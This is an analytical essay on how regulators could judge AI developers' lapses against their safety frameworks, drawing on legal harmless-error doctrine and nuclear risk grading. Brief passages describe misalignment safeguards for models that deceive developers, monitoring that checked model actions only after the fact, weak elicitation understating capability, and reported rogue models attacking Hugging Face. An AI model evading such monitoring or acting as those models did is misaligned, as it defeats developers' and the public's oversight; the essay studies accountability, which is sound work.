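Homewood and colleagues sort a reviewer's evidence into four tiers. Structural sources, such as system cards and board minutes, show how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as approval emails, show how it carries out its policies. Operational sources include staff interviews and message threads, and technical sources include evaluation results and system logs. The system card would show only what the company told the public, so to establish when the late evaluation took place, a reviewer would compare the evaluation log with the email approving the release.

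Reviewers can't check everything, so in Homewood and colleagues' method they test a random set of controls for each objective. Reviewers can sample the records behind a control in the same way, but a small sample can easily miss a rare lapse. Suppose a company has 100 evaluation records and five show a late test. A reviewer who picks ten at random has about a 42% chance of finding at least one of the five. The risk of missing a lapse may be acceptable for routine controls. But reviewers should check every release when it comes to the evaluations that decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. This is practical because a developer releases few enough models in a year.

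Records made before a decision are more useful than explanations given afterward. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. But a reviewer who sees only the final memo can't check this, and should ask for drafts, dissenting comments and questions from staff. In early 2026, Anthropic updated its policy on reporting noncompliance to let employees ask informally about potential violations. The dates of such questions could show when the company first had reason to suspect a problem.

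Homewood and colleagues expect that reviewers will sometimes be unable to determine whether a company complied. The reviewer should record that too, and it helps to add why, because better record-keeping would solve the problem if logs are missing, but not if the logs are complete and nobody can agree on what the promise required.

### Anthropic's late evaluations

On 15 October 2024, Anthropic published its first review of how well it had followed its own policy. The review is a rare example of a developer listing its own lapses, though it predates any statute requiring developers to follow their frameworks.

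The original policy, as quoted in the critical commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, required Anthropic to evaluate its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power used in training adjusted for better methods. Anthropic finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. According to Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), staff used the extra days to improve the evaluations.

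Even this simple rule was partly unclear. Anthropic called its definition of the interval ambiguous, and a reader commenting on *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* asked whether the three-month limit applied during training or only afterwards. A reviewer would need to establish when the three months began before counting the days.

Anthropic listed three other shortfalls. It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of a model's ability to act autonomously, although the policy could be read as requiring a formal update first. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance (elicitation), such as asking it to reason step by step or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its evaluations to establish the policy's safety margin, which was meant to allow for a sixfold increase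 in scale.

Anthropic concluded that all four posed minimal risk, partly because its evaluations still showed that its models were far enough from the thresholds. This argument is reasonable for the late evaluations but partly circular for the weak elicitation, because the reassuring scores came from tests that may have understated what the models could do. The conclusion could still be right if the scores were very low and the missing techniques normally add only a little. Anthropic said that an internal report disclosed these limitations, so a reviewer could have started from that report. The weak elicitation seems more serious than the three-day delay, although the delay is much easier to measure.

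Anthropic responded to three of the four shortfalls by changing or clarifying the policy, and to the fourth, weak elicitation, by tracking such gaps. It doubled the evaluation interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* calls the new rule weaker, which could be true even if Anthropic's explanation is too. The new version took effect on the day Anthropic disclosed the delay, and under the new rule there would have been no delay. A reviewer therefore has to judge the lapse against the old version and record the change separately.

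### Two Google releases

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model in late March 2025 and published its model card, the company's equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. In 2023 Google had signed voluntary commitments that called for public reports on significant new models. Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. The dates were not in dispute, so the question was whether the commitments covered a model that the public could use but the company labeled experimental. A reviewer should look at who could use the model and for what, since a company could otherwise postpone any document by calling the release experimental.

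A later case depended on which model Google had released. On 12 February 2026, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, whose evaluations still applied. Google later said that it had also done additional safety evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

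The inference is plausible but unproven, and the public can't check it. Google's deployment logs would show which model answered users' requests between 12 and 19 February, and its evaluation records would show when it ran the additional tests and on which model. If Google tested the new model before 12 February, it may have kept its promise to evaluate and only published a document late. If it tested the model afterwards, it relied on an older model's results to release a more capable one.

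### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reading of the April 2025 text, the framework requires security controls and safeguards against misuse at this level. It "probably" also requires safeguards against misalignment if the company uses the model internally at large scale. Misalignment safeguards are meant to catch a model that is deceiving its developer or working against it.

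The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) had described the framework's wording as "ambiguous" and explained that the company had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that the model lacked that ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

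The case depends on which reading is right. If High cyber capability is enough by itself, the system card supplies much of the evidence for a lapse. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for about five months, but only asynchronously, meaning it checked the models' actions after the fact and could not block them. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which it explains why its safeguards are sufficient.

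If OpenAI's reading is right, the reviewer has to establish whether the model had long-range autonomy, which is hard because OpenAI had no robust test for it. The company relied on proxy evaluations and expert judgement, including that of its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* makes this internal group responsible for overseeing the framework. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

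OpenAI seems to have been more cautious about cybersecurity than about long-range autonomy. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent even though it had no robust way to rule it out. This is partly explained by the test results, since the model had passed the warning level on all three cyber evaluations, while OpenAI said that the proxies for autonomy suggested the model lacked it. A reviewer would want to see those proxy scores and find out whether OpenAI had decided in advance what score would count as a warning.

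Internal records could also show whether the narrower reading was genuine. OpenAI's account would be much more credible if minutes from 2025 show staff applying the "in conjunction with" condition, and much less credible if staff had planned for the safeguards and the condition first appeared in January 2026, when the release was close. California's attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the public does not know whether anyone has asked for these records.

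### Disputes over meaning and disputes over importance

OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what the framework required. Anthropic accepted that it had finished late but argued that the delay did little harm. A regulator should treat these as different kinds of dispute, because they call for different evidence and have different consequences.

A reviewer settles a dispute over what a procedure means by looking at its text, how a reasonable reader would have understood it at the time, and how the company had applied it before. The model's capabilities are relevant only if the text makes them relevant, as OpenAI's reading does with autonomy. The reviewer settles a dispute over how important a missing step was by looking at the model, its users, and the decisions that depended on that step.

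Whether GPT-5.3-Codex turned out to be dangerous doesn't change what OpenAI had promised. A regulator therefore shouldn't conclude that the framework required the extra safeguards because the model seems dangerous, or that it didn't because the model seems harmless.

A numerical limit in a framework doesn't always prevent disputes over what it means. In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Anyone could check the score, but the framework apparently didn't specify which models the limit covered. Unless the framework contained an exception for coding models, xAI's argument looks weak, because a developer could exempt almost any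 model by describing its purpose narrowly.

When a framework is genuinely ambiguous, courts could interpret it for or against the developer. In contract cases, they may read an unclear clause against the party that wrote it, which here would be the developer. When a law imposes penalties, they often give the defendant the benefit of the doubt. A sensible compromise would be to judge whether there was a violation by how a reasonable reader would understand the text, and to consider any genuine ambiguity when setting the penalty. The developer can also avoid ambiguity more easily than anyone else. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model, which is persuasive because OpenAI controlled both the wording and the release date.

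If a regulator drops a case because a rule's wording is unclear, the same argument can come back with the next model. Dismissing a case because a three-day delay was trivial doesn't create this problem, since the rule is still clear. In February 2026, OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions. That July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

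### When a reporting delay begins

OpenAI reportedly learned in August 2026 of access to an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government on 10 September. The exact date in August is missing, so the delay could have been anywhere from 10 to 40 days. Under California's 15-day limit, OpenAI would have been on time only if it learned on or after 26 August. That limit covers reports to California's own emergency office, so the comparison only shows that a missing date can determine whether a report counts as late.

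"Learned" also needs a definition. An automated alert might come first, then an engineer's confirmation, and then a message to the lawyers, with days between each. A reviewer should record all three dates, because the deadline might run from any of them.

A reviewer would also have to find a rule that required OpenAI to tell Australia at all, such as an Australian law, a contract or a promise in one of OpenAI's own documents. The company's disclosure rules date from September 2026, so they may not have applied to what it did in August.

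### The fact sheet

A reviewer who has established a lapse, or a probable one, can write a short record of the facts so that someone else can judge it later without repeating the investigation. Six facts are the most important to include.

The record should first state whether the duty concerned evaluation, documentation, reporting or safeguards, and whether it came from a statute, a binding framework or a voluntary policy. It should then give the start and end dates of the lapse and the reason for choosing them. The reviewer should also list what the company released or started using between those dates, including models available only to its own staff, because three days without an evaluation would mean little if nothing changed but could mean a lot if the company released a new model on the second day.

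The record should name who knew about the lapse, what they knew and when, because an engineer may have known about a missed test while the executive who approved the release did not. The reviewer should also note whether the company reported the lapse before anyone asked, and whether its account was accurate. The record should include earlier lapses of the same kind, even those the company has corrected, because they may later justify a stronger response.

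The table applies these headings to the four main cases, using public information.

| Fact | Anthropic's late evaluations | Gemini 2.5 Pro model card | GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of duty | Evaluation; voluntary policy | Documentation; voluntary commitment | Safeguards; framework the Midas Project treats as binding | Reporting; rule not identified |
| Duration | 3 days | About 3 weeks | From 5 February 2026, if required; end unclear | 10 to 40 days |
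| Released meanwhile | Not disclosed | The model itself, as "experimental" | The model itself | Not established |
| Knowledge | Not disclosed who knew, or when | Google knew the card was still to come | OpenAI knew of the unclear wording by the release | OpenAI knew at some point in August |
| Self-report | Yes, in public | No formal report; absence visible to users | Described its monitoring; denied a violation | Told the government on 10 September |
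| Repetition | One of four shortfalls in the first review | Deep Think questioned in February 2026 | Same safeguards questioned in July 2026 | Not established |

The reviewer should also record on the sheet what the company did afterwards. In February, OpenAI's internal monitoring could not block anything, but by November 2026 the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed "blocking safeguards" among its protections. This is an improvement if the safeguards work as OpenAI describes. But adding them later doesn't prove that the framework required them in February, and treating it as proof would give developers a reason to delay repairs.

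Finally, the reviewer should judge how certain it is that a lapse occurred separately from how serious it would be. Otherwise, a certain but minor lapse and a doubtful but grave one could both be labelled "moderate". The minor one probably needs no further investigation, but for the grave one the reviewer needs to request the missing records.

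## Testing whether the lapse could have changed the decision

Once a regulator has the facts of a lapse, it can apply the prejudice test, which compares the decision the developer made with the one it would probably have made if it had followed the procedure. Courts use versions of this test when a judge, a lawyer or a government agency breaks a procedural rule. If the breach made no difference to the outcome, lawyers call it a "harmless error", and the court leaves the outcome in place.

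Courts differ over how likely a different outcome has to be and who has to prove it. Both points matter for AI because, when an evaluation was missed, it is often uncertain whether doing it would have changed the decision.

### How American courts review agencies' mistakes

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most lawsuits against US federal agencies, requires courts to take "due account" of "the rule of prejudicial error" (U.S. Code, 2011). The U.S. Supreme Court explained the rule in *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), a dispute over a veterans' statute that uses the same words.

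The Department of Veterans Affairs must tell a veteran who applies for disability benefits what further evidence the claim needs and who has to supply it. Woodrow Sanders blamed a 1944 bazooka explosion for his near-blindness in one eye. The department told him what evidence was missing but not who had to provide it. Patricia Simmons had lost hearing in her left ear during her service. The department sent her only general advice, which didn't explain what she had to show in her own case.

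A lower court had presumed that every mistake of this kind was harmful unless the department showed that the veteran already knew the missing information or could not legally have received the benefit. The Supreme Court rejected this approach as too rigid, by six votes to three. It held that judges should look at the record of each case, and that the person challenging an agency's decision normally has to explain how the mistake caused harm.

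Sanders lost because, in decades of pursuing his claim, he had never identified any evidence that a better letter would have led him to obtain. Simmons's hearing, however, had kept getting worse, and she had missed a medical examination because she received no notice of it. The examination might have revealed further hearing loss, so the Court sent her case back for the lower court to decide whether the department should reconsider.

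The Court also left room for judges to learn from experience that certain mistakes have a "natural effect" of doing harm, and to let that knowledge influence later cases without controlling them. An AI regulator could do the same. After a few years, it might find that late tests on final versions of models often lead companies to change their safeguards, while late annual reviews almost never do. It could then start from that expectation and let the evidence in a particular case override it. The AI laws are too new for any regulator to have such a record yet.

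In 2025 the Supreme Court took a similar view of incomplete studies. US agencies have to prepare an environmental impact statement before they approve certain large projects, and opponents of a railway in Utah argued that its statement was too narrow. The Court ruled against them by eight votes to none, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. In a passage that the law firm Fredrikson quotes, the Court said that even a deficient statement "does not necessarily require" a court to cancel the approval. To cancel it, a court needs some reason to believe that the agency might have refused the project if it had written a fuller statement.

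Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, points out that this passage could be a harmless-error rule or an endorsement of sending a study back for more work while leaving the approval in force. On the second reading, a court can find that a mistake mattered and still let the project continue.

An environmental statement, like a dangerous-capability evaluation, is a study that someone has to finish before approving something. But an agency can find that a railway would cause serious environmental harm and still lawfully approve it. A developer whose framework requires stronger safeguards above a threshold has less freedom once it knows that its model has crossed that threshold. A missing evaluation result is therefore more likely than a missing environmental finding to have changed what the decision-maker was allowed to do.

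### How likely a different outcome has to be

American criminal law has two very different standards. In *Chapman v. California* (1967), a prosecutor had repeatedly told jurors that they could hold the defendants' silence against them, which the Supreme Court ruled unconstitutional soon after the trial. The Court held that a conviction can be upheld despite such an error only if the reviewing court believes beyond a reasonable doubt that the error was harmless. The state had to prove this because it was the "beneficiary of the error". The defendants won, even though the evidence against them was reasonably strong, because fair-minded jurors might have acquitted them without the comments.

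The standard is less generous to defendants when their own lawyer made the mistake. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), the defendant has to show a "reasonable probability" that the result would have been different without the mistake. That probability can be below 50%, but it must be high enough to undermine confidence in the outcome. A conceivable effect is not enough, because almost anything a lawyer does could conceivably affect a trial.

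English law is stricter with people who challenge public bodies. The *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* added section 31(2A) to the Senior Courts Act 1981, which requires the High Court to refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the applicant would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct. The court can depart from this rule for reasons of exceptional public interest, but must certify that it is doing so. The public body can also raise the point at the start and stop the case before a full hearing.

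A recent immigration case shows how hard it can be to predict a discretionary decision. Ms Hippolyte wanted to live in the UK permanently but did not meet the criteria, and the Home Secretary never considered making an exception. UK Human Rights Blog's *Substantially Different* (2026) reports that the first judge found this failure unlawful but refused a remedy because he thought the outcome would very likely have been the same. The Court of Appeal overturned the refusal. Jackson, in *The "highly likely" test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act*, describes this as the first time an appeal court had reversed a refusal under section 31(2A).

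Many decisions in AI frameworks are discretionary too. A company might say that its safety staff would have approved the release whatever the missing test had shown. A regulator should be sceptical of this claim if the staff never discussed the possibility of a bad result.

### Losing a protection without changing the result

In *Danthony*, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État (2011), held that a procedural defect can make a decision unlawful either if it could have influenced the decision or if it deprived the people concerned of a "guarantee", meaning a procedural protection.

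The case concerned a decree that merged two elite colleges. Each college's board had to request the merger separately, after hearing from a committee that included staff representatives. Instead, the two boards met together and voted before the committees gave their opinions. The Conseil d'État found that the joint meeting could have influenced the votes, even though the boards voted separately and their members had known about the plan for months. The late consultation also deprived the staff representatives of a guarantee based on workers' constitutional right to take part in decisions about their working conditions. For this second defect, the Conseil d'État did not ask whether the staff's opinion would have stopped the merger.

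The court annulled the decree but delayed the annulment's effect by about six months, because cancelling the merger retroactively would have cast doubt on the college's contracts and the position of its students and teachers.

French courts don't treat every formality as a guarantee. *Application de la jurisprudence Danthony en matière d'environnement et d'urbanisme* (2014) describes a dispute over a land-use plan for a tourist complex. A clerk instead of a judge had signed the appointment of the person to run the public inquiry, and the court ruled that this did not make the plan unlawful. Two years after *Danthony*, the Conseil d'État (2013) held that a mistake in advertising a public inquiry matters only if it could have left the people concerned poorly informed or could have influenced the inquiry's results.

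The French rule would catch some AI lapses that the American rule for agencies would probably excuse. Suppose a framework promises outside evaluators ten days with a model before release, and the company gives them two. If the company's own tests were thorough and the scores were low, eight more days might not have changed the decision. But the promise protected the public in case the company misjudged its own model, and the public lost most of that protection. A wrong date on one page of a system card would be harmless under either rule.

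A similar problem arises when the missing step is itself a safeguard. If the Midas Project is right that GPT-5.3-Codex was missing safeguards, a regulator would not need to work out whether a later decision would have been different, because the lapse directly reduced protection.

It is harder to say which steps in a framework count as guarantees, and for whom. The staff representatives at the French colleges were a small, known group, but the people a dangerous-capability evaluation protects are usually impossible to name. Courts also grant a remedy for some breaches, which lawyers call structural errors, without proof that they affected the outcome.

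### Which decision, and compared with what

For an evaluation lapse, the decision is usually to release a model or to keep its existing safeguards. The regulator should name the decision and its date, then imagine that the developer had done the evaluation properly and on time. Everything else stays the same, including the model, the threshold and the developer's other evidence.

The regulator also has to consider how the developer would have responded to the result. In *Strickland*, the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to assume a decision-maker who is "reasonably, conscientiously, and impartially applying the standards that govern the decision", so a defendant cannot rely on the chance that a lawless judge would have let him off. For an AI developer, the same assumption would work against the party claiming that the lapse made no difference. A company could not defend itself by proving that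 its executives would have ignored a bad score because a competitor was about to release a model, since that would let it use its own recklessness as a defence.

Sometimes a high score could not have made much difference because the developer was already taking precautions against the capability being tested. For example, OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. If it had missed one of the model's cyber evaluations, a high score on that evaluation would probably not have led to stronger cyber safeguards, unless it suggested an even higher level of capability. The omission could still matter for other reasons, such as what the company told its customers.

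A high score may also lead to a discussion instead of an automatic decision, as it does at OpenAI. The regulator should then ask whether a proper result would have required that discussion, and whether the discussion could reasonably have ended in stronger safeguards or a delay. The answer depends partly on the rest of the evidence. *Strickland* notes that an error is more likely to have affected a weakly supported verdict than one with overwhelming support. A missing test likewise matters less if five other good tests all gave reassuring results.

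For a reporting lapse, the decision that could have changed is usually made by someone other than the developer. For example, a state office could have warned other companies if it had known about an incident sooner.

### Rerunning the evaluation

The most direct evidence about a missed evaluation comes from running it properly. Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards if a model solves at least 50% of a set of 200 hacking tasks. The developer tested only an early version and released the final version with its ordinary safeguards. The regulator then has the developer run all 200 tasks on the version it released.

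If the model solves 62 tasks, its score is 31%. Some of that score is luck, so the regulator calculates a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of underlying success rates that fit the result. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, a common approximation is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This gives 31% plus or minus 6.4 percentage points, or about 25% to 37%, all of which is well below the threshold. A timely test would almost certainly have led to the same decision, which suggests the lapse caused no prejudice.

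If the model solves 94 tasks instead, its score is 47%, with an interval from about 40% to 54%. The score is below the threshold, but the interval includes it, so the regulator cannot rule out prejudice.

The developer would have acted on a single score, which would also have depended partly on luck. If all the tasks are equally hard and success on one doesn't affect success on another, a timely test of the model that scored 47% would have had about a 29% chance of reaching the 50% threshold. For the model that scored 31%, the chance is well below one in a thousand. These figures are probably too high, because some tasks are easier than others and a model will tend to solve the same ones each time. The regulator can check them by having the developer run the same 200 tasks ten more times and counting how often the score reaches 50%.

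A 29% chance of a different result would meet some legal standards but not others. The table applies the rules above to the two scores, assuming the rerun is reliable. The legal phrases have no fixed percentages, so the last column involves some judgement.

| Standard | What it requires | Rerun at 31% | Rerun at 47% |
|---|---|---|---|
| US criminal trial, constitutional error | State proves the error harmless beyond reasonable doubt | Probably harmless | Not harmless |
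| US criminal trial, defence lawyer's error | Defendant shows a reasonable probability of a different result | No prejudice | Arguably prejudice |
| More likely than not | Challenger shows more than a 50% chance of a different result | No prejudice | No prejudice |
| England and Wales | Court refuses a remedy if the same outcome is highly likely | Remedy refused | Remedy probably still available |
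| France, influence on the decision | Defect was capable of influencing the decision | No influence | Probably capable of influence |

The 47% case resembles Simmons's, in which the evidence was mixed and the Supreme Court asked for it to be reconsidered. The 31% case is closer to Sanders's.

The regulator should also check the result against any threshold that would have required the developer to act differently. If this framework required extra testing above a warning level of 40%, a timely result of 47% would have triggered that testing, even though the model never reached 50%.

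### What a rerun can miss

A rerun is useful only if it tests the right model, which was also an issue in the dispute over Google's Deep Think. By the time a regulator asks for a rerun, the developer may have updated the model, changed its instructions or added filters that block dangerous requests. Developers therefore need to keep a copy of each version they release, along with the software and settings around it.

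Weak elicitation can also make a rerun understate what the model can do. A model that solves 31% of the tasks on its first attempt might solve 55% with better techniques. If the original evaluation should have used those techniques, the rerun has to use them too. Otherwise the developer can repeat the mistake and cite the low score as proof that the mistake was harmless.

The developer couldn't have used techniques that researchers discovered after the release, so a higher score with those techniques doesn't show that a timely test would have changed the decision. It may show that the model was more dangerous than anyone knew, which matters for the harm test. The regulator can run the evaluation with and without the later techniques, as long as it clearly labels which results used them.

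Hindsight can also distort the answer. People may dismiss the missing test as a formality if nobody misused the model, or assume after a disaster that any competent test would have revealed the danger. In *Strickland*, the Supreme Court told judges assessing a lawyer's conduct to avoid hindsight and reconstruct the circumstances at the time. A regulator can partly guard against hindsight by agreeing on the rerun's method and the meaning of each range of scores before anyone sees a result.

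Agreeing in advance also stops the developer from choosing among several reruns. Suppose the model solves half of the tasks on average. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, that score will average about 46%, under the same simple assumptions as before.

Some of what a timely evaluation would have shown may be impossible to recover. Justice Thurgood Marshall made a similar point in his *Strickland* dissent, arguing that evidence of the harm a bad lawyer did can be missing from the record because the lawyer was bad. An evaluator who reads a model's answers before release might notice something odd, ask for a different test and find a danger that the original tasks did not cover. Rerunning those tasks two months later can reproduce the score, but it can't show what else the evaluator might have asked to test.

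Even when a skipped test is rerun perfectly, the prejudice test is a poor guide to how much a regulator should trust a company in future. Two companies might skip the same test for the same reason, without knowing what the score would have been. If one later gets 31% and the other 60%, only the second lapse is clearly prejudicial, although the companies were equally careless.

### How well the courts' rules fit AI developers

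Most of these rules protect a finished decision from someone who wants to undo it. The veteran had to explain how the veterans department's mistake had hurt him. Courts accept this partly because reopening decisions is expensive and most small mistakes don't affect the outcome.

The AI developer responsible for a lapse also holds the logs, the internal messages and the model. The public bears the risk but can see almost none of this evidence. The regulator also often seeks a penalty or a change in practice, and neither requires a court to undo the release. The value of leaving finished decisions alone is therefore a weaker reason to excuse the lapse.

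The prejudice test also has a smaller role under the AI statutes. The attorney general can consider prejudice when deciding whether to sue, and a court can consider it when setting the penalty. But any breach of a large developer's framework violates California's SB 53, even if the company proves that the lapse was harmless.

Regulators shouldn't copy the shortcut that the U.S. Supreme Court allowed in *Strickland*, which lets judges dismiss a claim for lack of prejudice without deciding whether the lawyer performed badly. This saves time for judges who will probably never see the lawyer again, but an AI regulator will deal with the same few companies many times and needs to know whether each one has followed its framework.

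### Who should have to prove prejudice

The first argument for making the regulator prove prejudice is that courts normally expect whoever seeks a penalty to prove the facts that justify it, and the regulator is seeking one. In *Chapman*, the burden of proof fell on the state, which was trying to uphold two people's convictions. A developer facing a large fine could argue that it is in the same position as those defendants.

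Requiring someone to prove a negative can also be unfair. In *Sanders*, the U.S. Supreme Court objected to a rule under which the department might have to show that no helpful evidence existed anywhere. A developer would face a similar problem if it had to prove that no competent evaluator could have found anything worrying. If it could never meet that burden, every late test would count as serious. Companies would then have less reason to report small lapses voluntarily, because they could not show that the lapses were minor.

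Courts' reasons for making the challenger prove harm can also support putting the burden on the developer. The Supreme Court expected Sanders to explain the harm because a challenger is usually at least as well placed to do so as the other side. A state attorney general, who has never seen the model's test results, is less well placed than the developer. In *Strickland* the defendant had to prove prejudice partly because the government is not responsible for a defence lawyer's mistakes and cannot prevent them, whereas a developer is responsible for its own evaluations and can prevent most lapses. The developer may also be the beneficiary of the error, in the language of *Chapman*, if skipping a test let it release a model sooner.

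Justice David Souter, dissenting in *Sanders*, argued that making the department prove its mistakes harmless would give it a strong reason to send proper letters. He also cited a case in which a court had found it normally inappropriate to put the burden of proof on the challenger when an agency had completely failed to follow the procedure for public comment. This suggests distinguishing between AI developers that ran an imperfect evaluation and those that ran none, since an imperfect evaluation at least leaves the regulator some evidence.

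Proving a negative is less of a worry when a test can be rerun. The developer has to run a known test on a known model, which it had promised to do anyway, rather than search the world for missing evidence. The argument is weaker when nobody can redo the missed step, as with a missed meeting or an outside review that never took place.

### Moving the burden

Insurance law offers a compromise. Policyholders must promptly tell their insurer about an accident or lawsuit so that the insurer can investigate. Under New York's traditional rule, an insurer could generally refuse to pay if notice was late, even when the delay had not harmed it, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *The Emergence of Prejudice As a Necessary Element of an Insurer's Late* (2007).

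The state has since changed the rule. According to a decision from the New York Courts (2016), since January 2009 an insurer cannot refuse to pay because of late notice unless the delay caused prejudice, meaning that it "materially" impaired the insurer's ability to investigate or defend the claim. If the notice arrived within two years of the time the policy required, the insurer must prove prejudice. If it arrived later, the policyholder must prove that there was none.

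The shift in the burden of proof can decide a case. In *Hernandez Castillo v Prince Plaza, LLC*, a New York case, the insurer had the burden and failed to meet it. In a later New York case, the policyholders had the burden because the notice came almost two and a half years after the lawsuit began, and they also failed to meet it.

A party that acts late can also find it hard to show that the delay harmed nobody. Simpson Thacher's *New York Appellate Court Rules That Late Notice Relieves Insurer of Duty* (2025) describes a company that waited more than two years before asking a second insurer to defend it. The court held that the company's vigorous defense of the lawsuit in the meantime did not prove a lack of prejudice.

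This rule fits late incident reports better than late evaluations. A developer that reports an incident to the state a month late might say that it investigated the incident excellently itself. The state could reply that it lost the chance to question staff while their memories were fresh, or to warn another company with the same weakness. If some rule did require OpenAI to tell Australia sooner about access to the Medicare portal, a regulator would ask what Australian officials could have done during the 10 to 40 days they didn't know.

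Two years would be far too long for AI, because a developer may replace a model several times in that period. The burden of proof could instead shift when the evidence disappears. A regulator would first have to establish the lapse and show that the missed step was supposed to inform a decision, such as a release. The developer would then have to rerun the step properly or explain why that is impossible. If the developer had kept the released version and the original records, the regulator would still have to persuade the court that the lapse was prejudicial. If the developer had deleted them, any doubt would count against it.

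This arrangement would give developers a reason to keep good records without treating every late test as serious. But a company might lose a file by accident, and a court would need to allow for that. It would also be unfair to apply this arrangement to models that developers released before anyone told them what records to keep.

The regulator would still have to choose how likely a different decision must be. A lower standard makes sense for opening an investigation or asking for more tests, because a mistake there does the developer little harm. For a heavy fine that depends on prejudice, the regulator should have to show that a different decision was more likely than not. The 47% rerun would therefore justify further tests but not, on its own, the heavy fine. If the developer had deleted the released version and could offer only a 47% score from a later one, the court could resolve the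 doubt against the developer.

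## Testing how much the lapse raised the risk of harm

Two lapses can be equally likely to have changed a release decision but create very different amounts of danger. If the developer had run the evaluation it skipped, the result might have held back a model that helps skilled hackers work slightly faster, or one that helps a biology student make a weapon. A regulator applying the harm test assesses this danger, usually as an increase in risk rather than as actual harm, because most lapses hurt nobody.

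Regulators of nuclear plants, mines, clinical trials and banks already sort violations in roughly this way. They differ on what counts as harm and how likely it has to be, so they would judge the same skipped AI evaluation differently.

### How a nuclear deficiency gets its colour

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the most mathematical test. An inspector who notices a problem first decides whether it is a "performance deficiency". Under the NRC's *Issue Screening Directions* (2026), a problem qualifies if the plant's operator failed to meet a requirement or standard and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the problem. The standard can be the operator's own, so breaking a promise in a company procedure can count, much as it does under California's SB 53.

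The inspector then decides whether the deficiency is "more than minor". The operator still has to correct a minor violation, but inspectors don't normally write it up or take enforcement action, according to the NRC's *Examples of Minor Issues* (2023). Anything more than minor becomes a finding, and the NRC gives it a colour.

For many findings, the colour depends on how much the fault raises core-damage frequency, the estimated chance per year of an accident that damages the reactor's fuel. Analysts estimate this frequency with the fault present and subtract the plant's normal frequency. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) sets the range of increases for each colour.

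| Colour | Added core-damage frequency per year | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Very low significance; performance is acceptable |
| White | Above that, up to 1 in 100,000 | Low significance; minimal reduction in safety margin |
| Yellow | Above that, up to 1 in 10,000 | Moderate significance; significant reduction in safety margin |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | High significance; the loss of safety margin may be unacceptable |

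The limits are ten times lower for accidents that would release a large amount of radioactivity early.

Suppose a bad maintenance procedure leaves a backup pump unable to work. Without the pump, the plant's core-damage frequency is 5 in 100,000 a year instead of 2 in 100,000. If the pump was out of action for 73 days, a fifth of a year, the added risk is

(5 × 10⁻⁵ − 2 × 10⁻⁵) × 73/365 = 6 × 10⁻⁶

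or 6 in a million, and the finding is White. If the pump was out for the whole year, the added risk is 3 in 100,000 and the finding is Yellow.

The NRC grades the operator's mistake by its effect on the plant. If a pump breaks and nobody made a mistake, the NRC gives no colour rating, however dangerous the breakdown was. An AI incident can likewise happen without a lapse.

The colour also depends on the plant's other protections. Since 2015 the NRC has made about 70% fewer findings above Green each year than it did between 2000 and 2014. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) attributes much of the fall to plant modifications that made each equipment failure less risky. The same mistake can therefore get a better colour at a safer plant. That suits a regulator who wants to know how much danger the public was in, but it makes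 the colour a poor measure of how careful the operator was.

### Where the nuclear test depends on judgement

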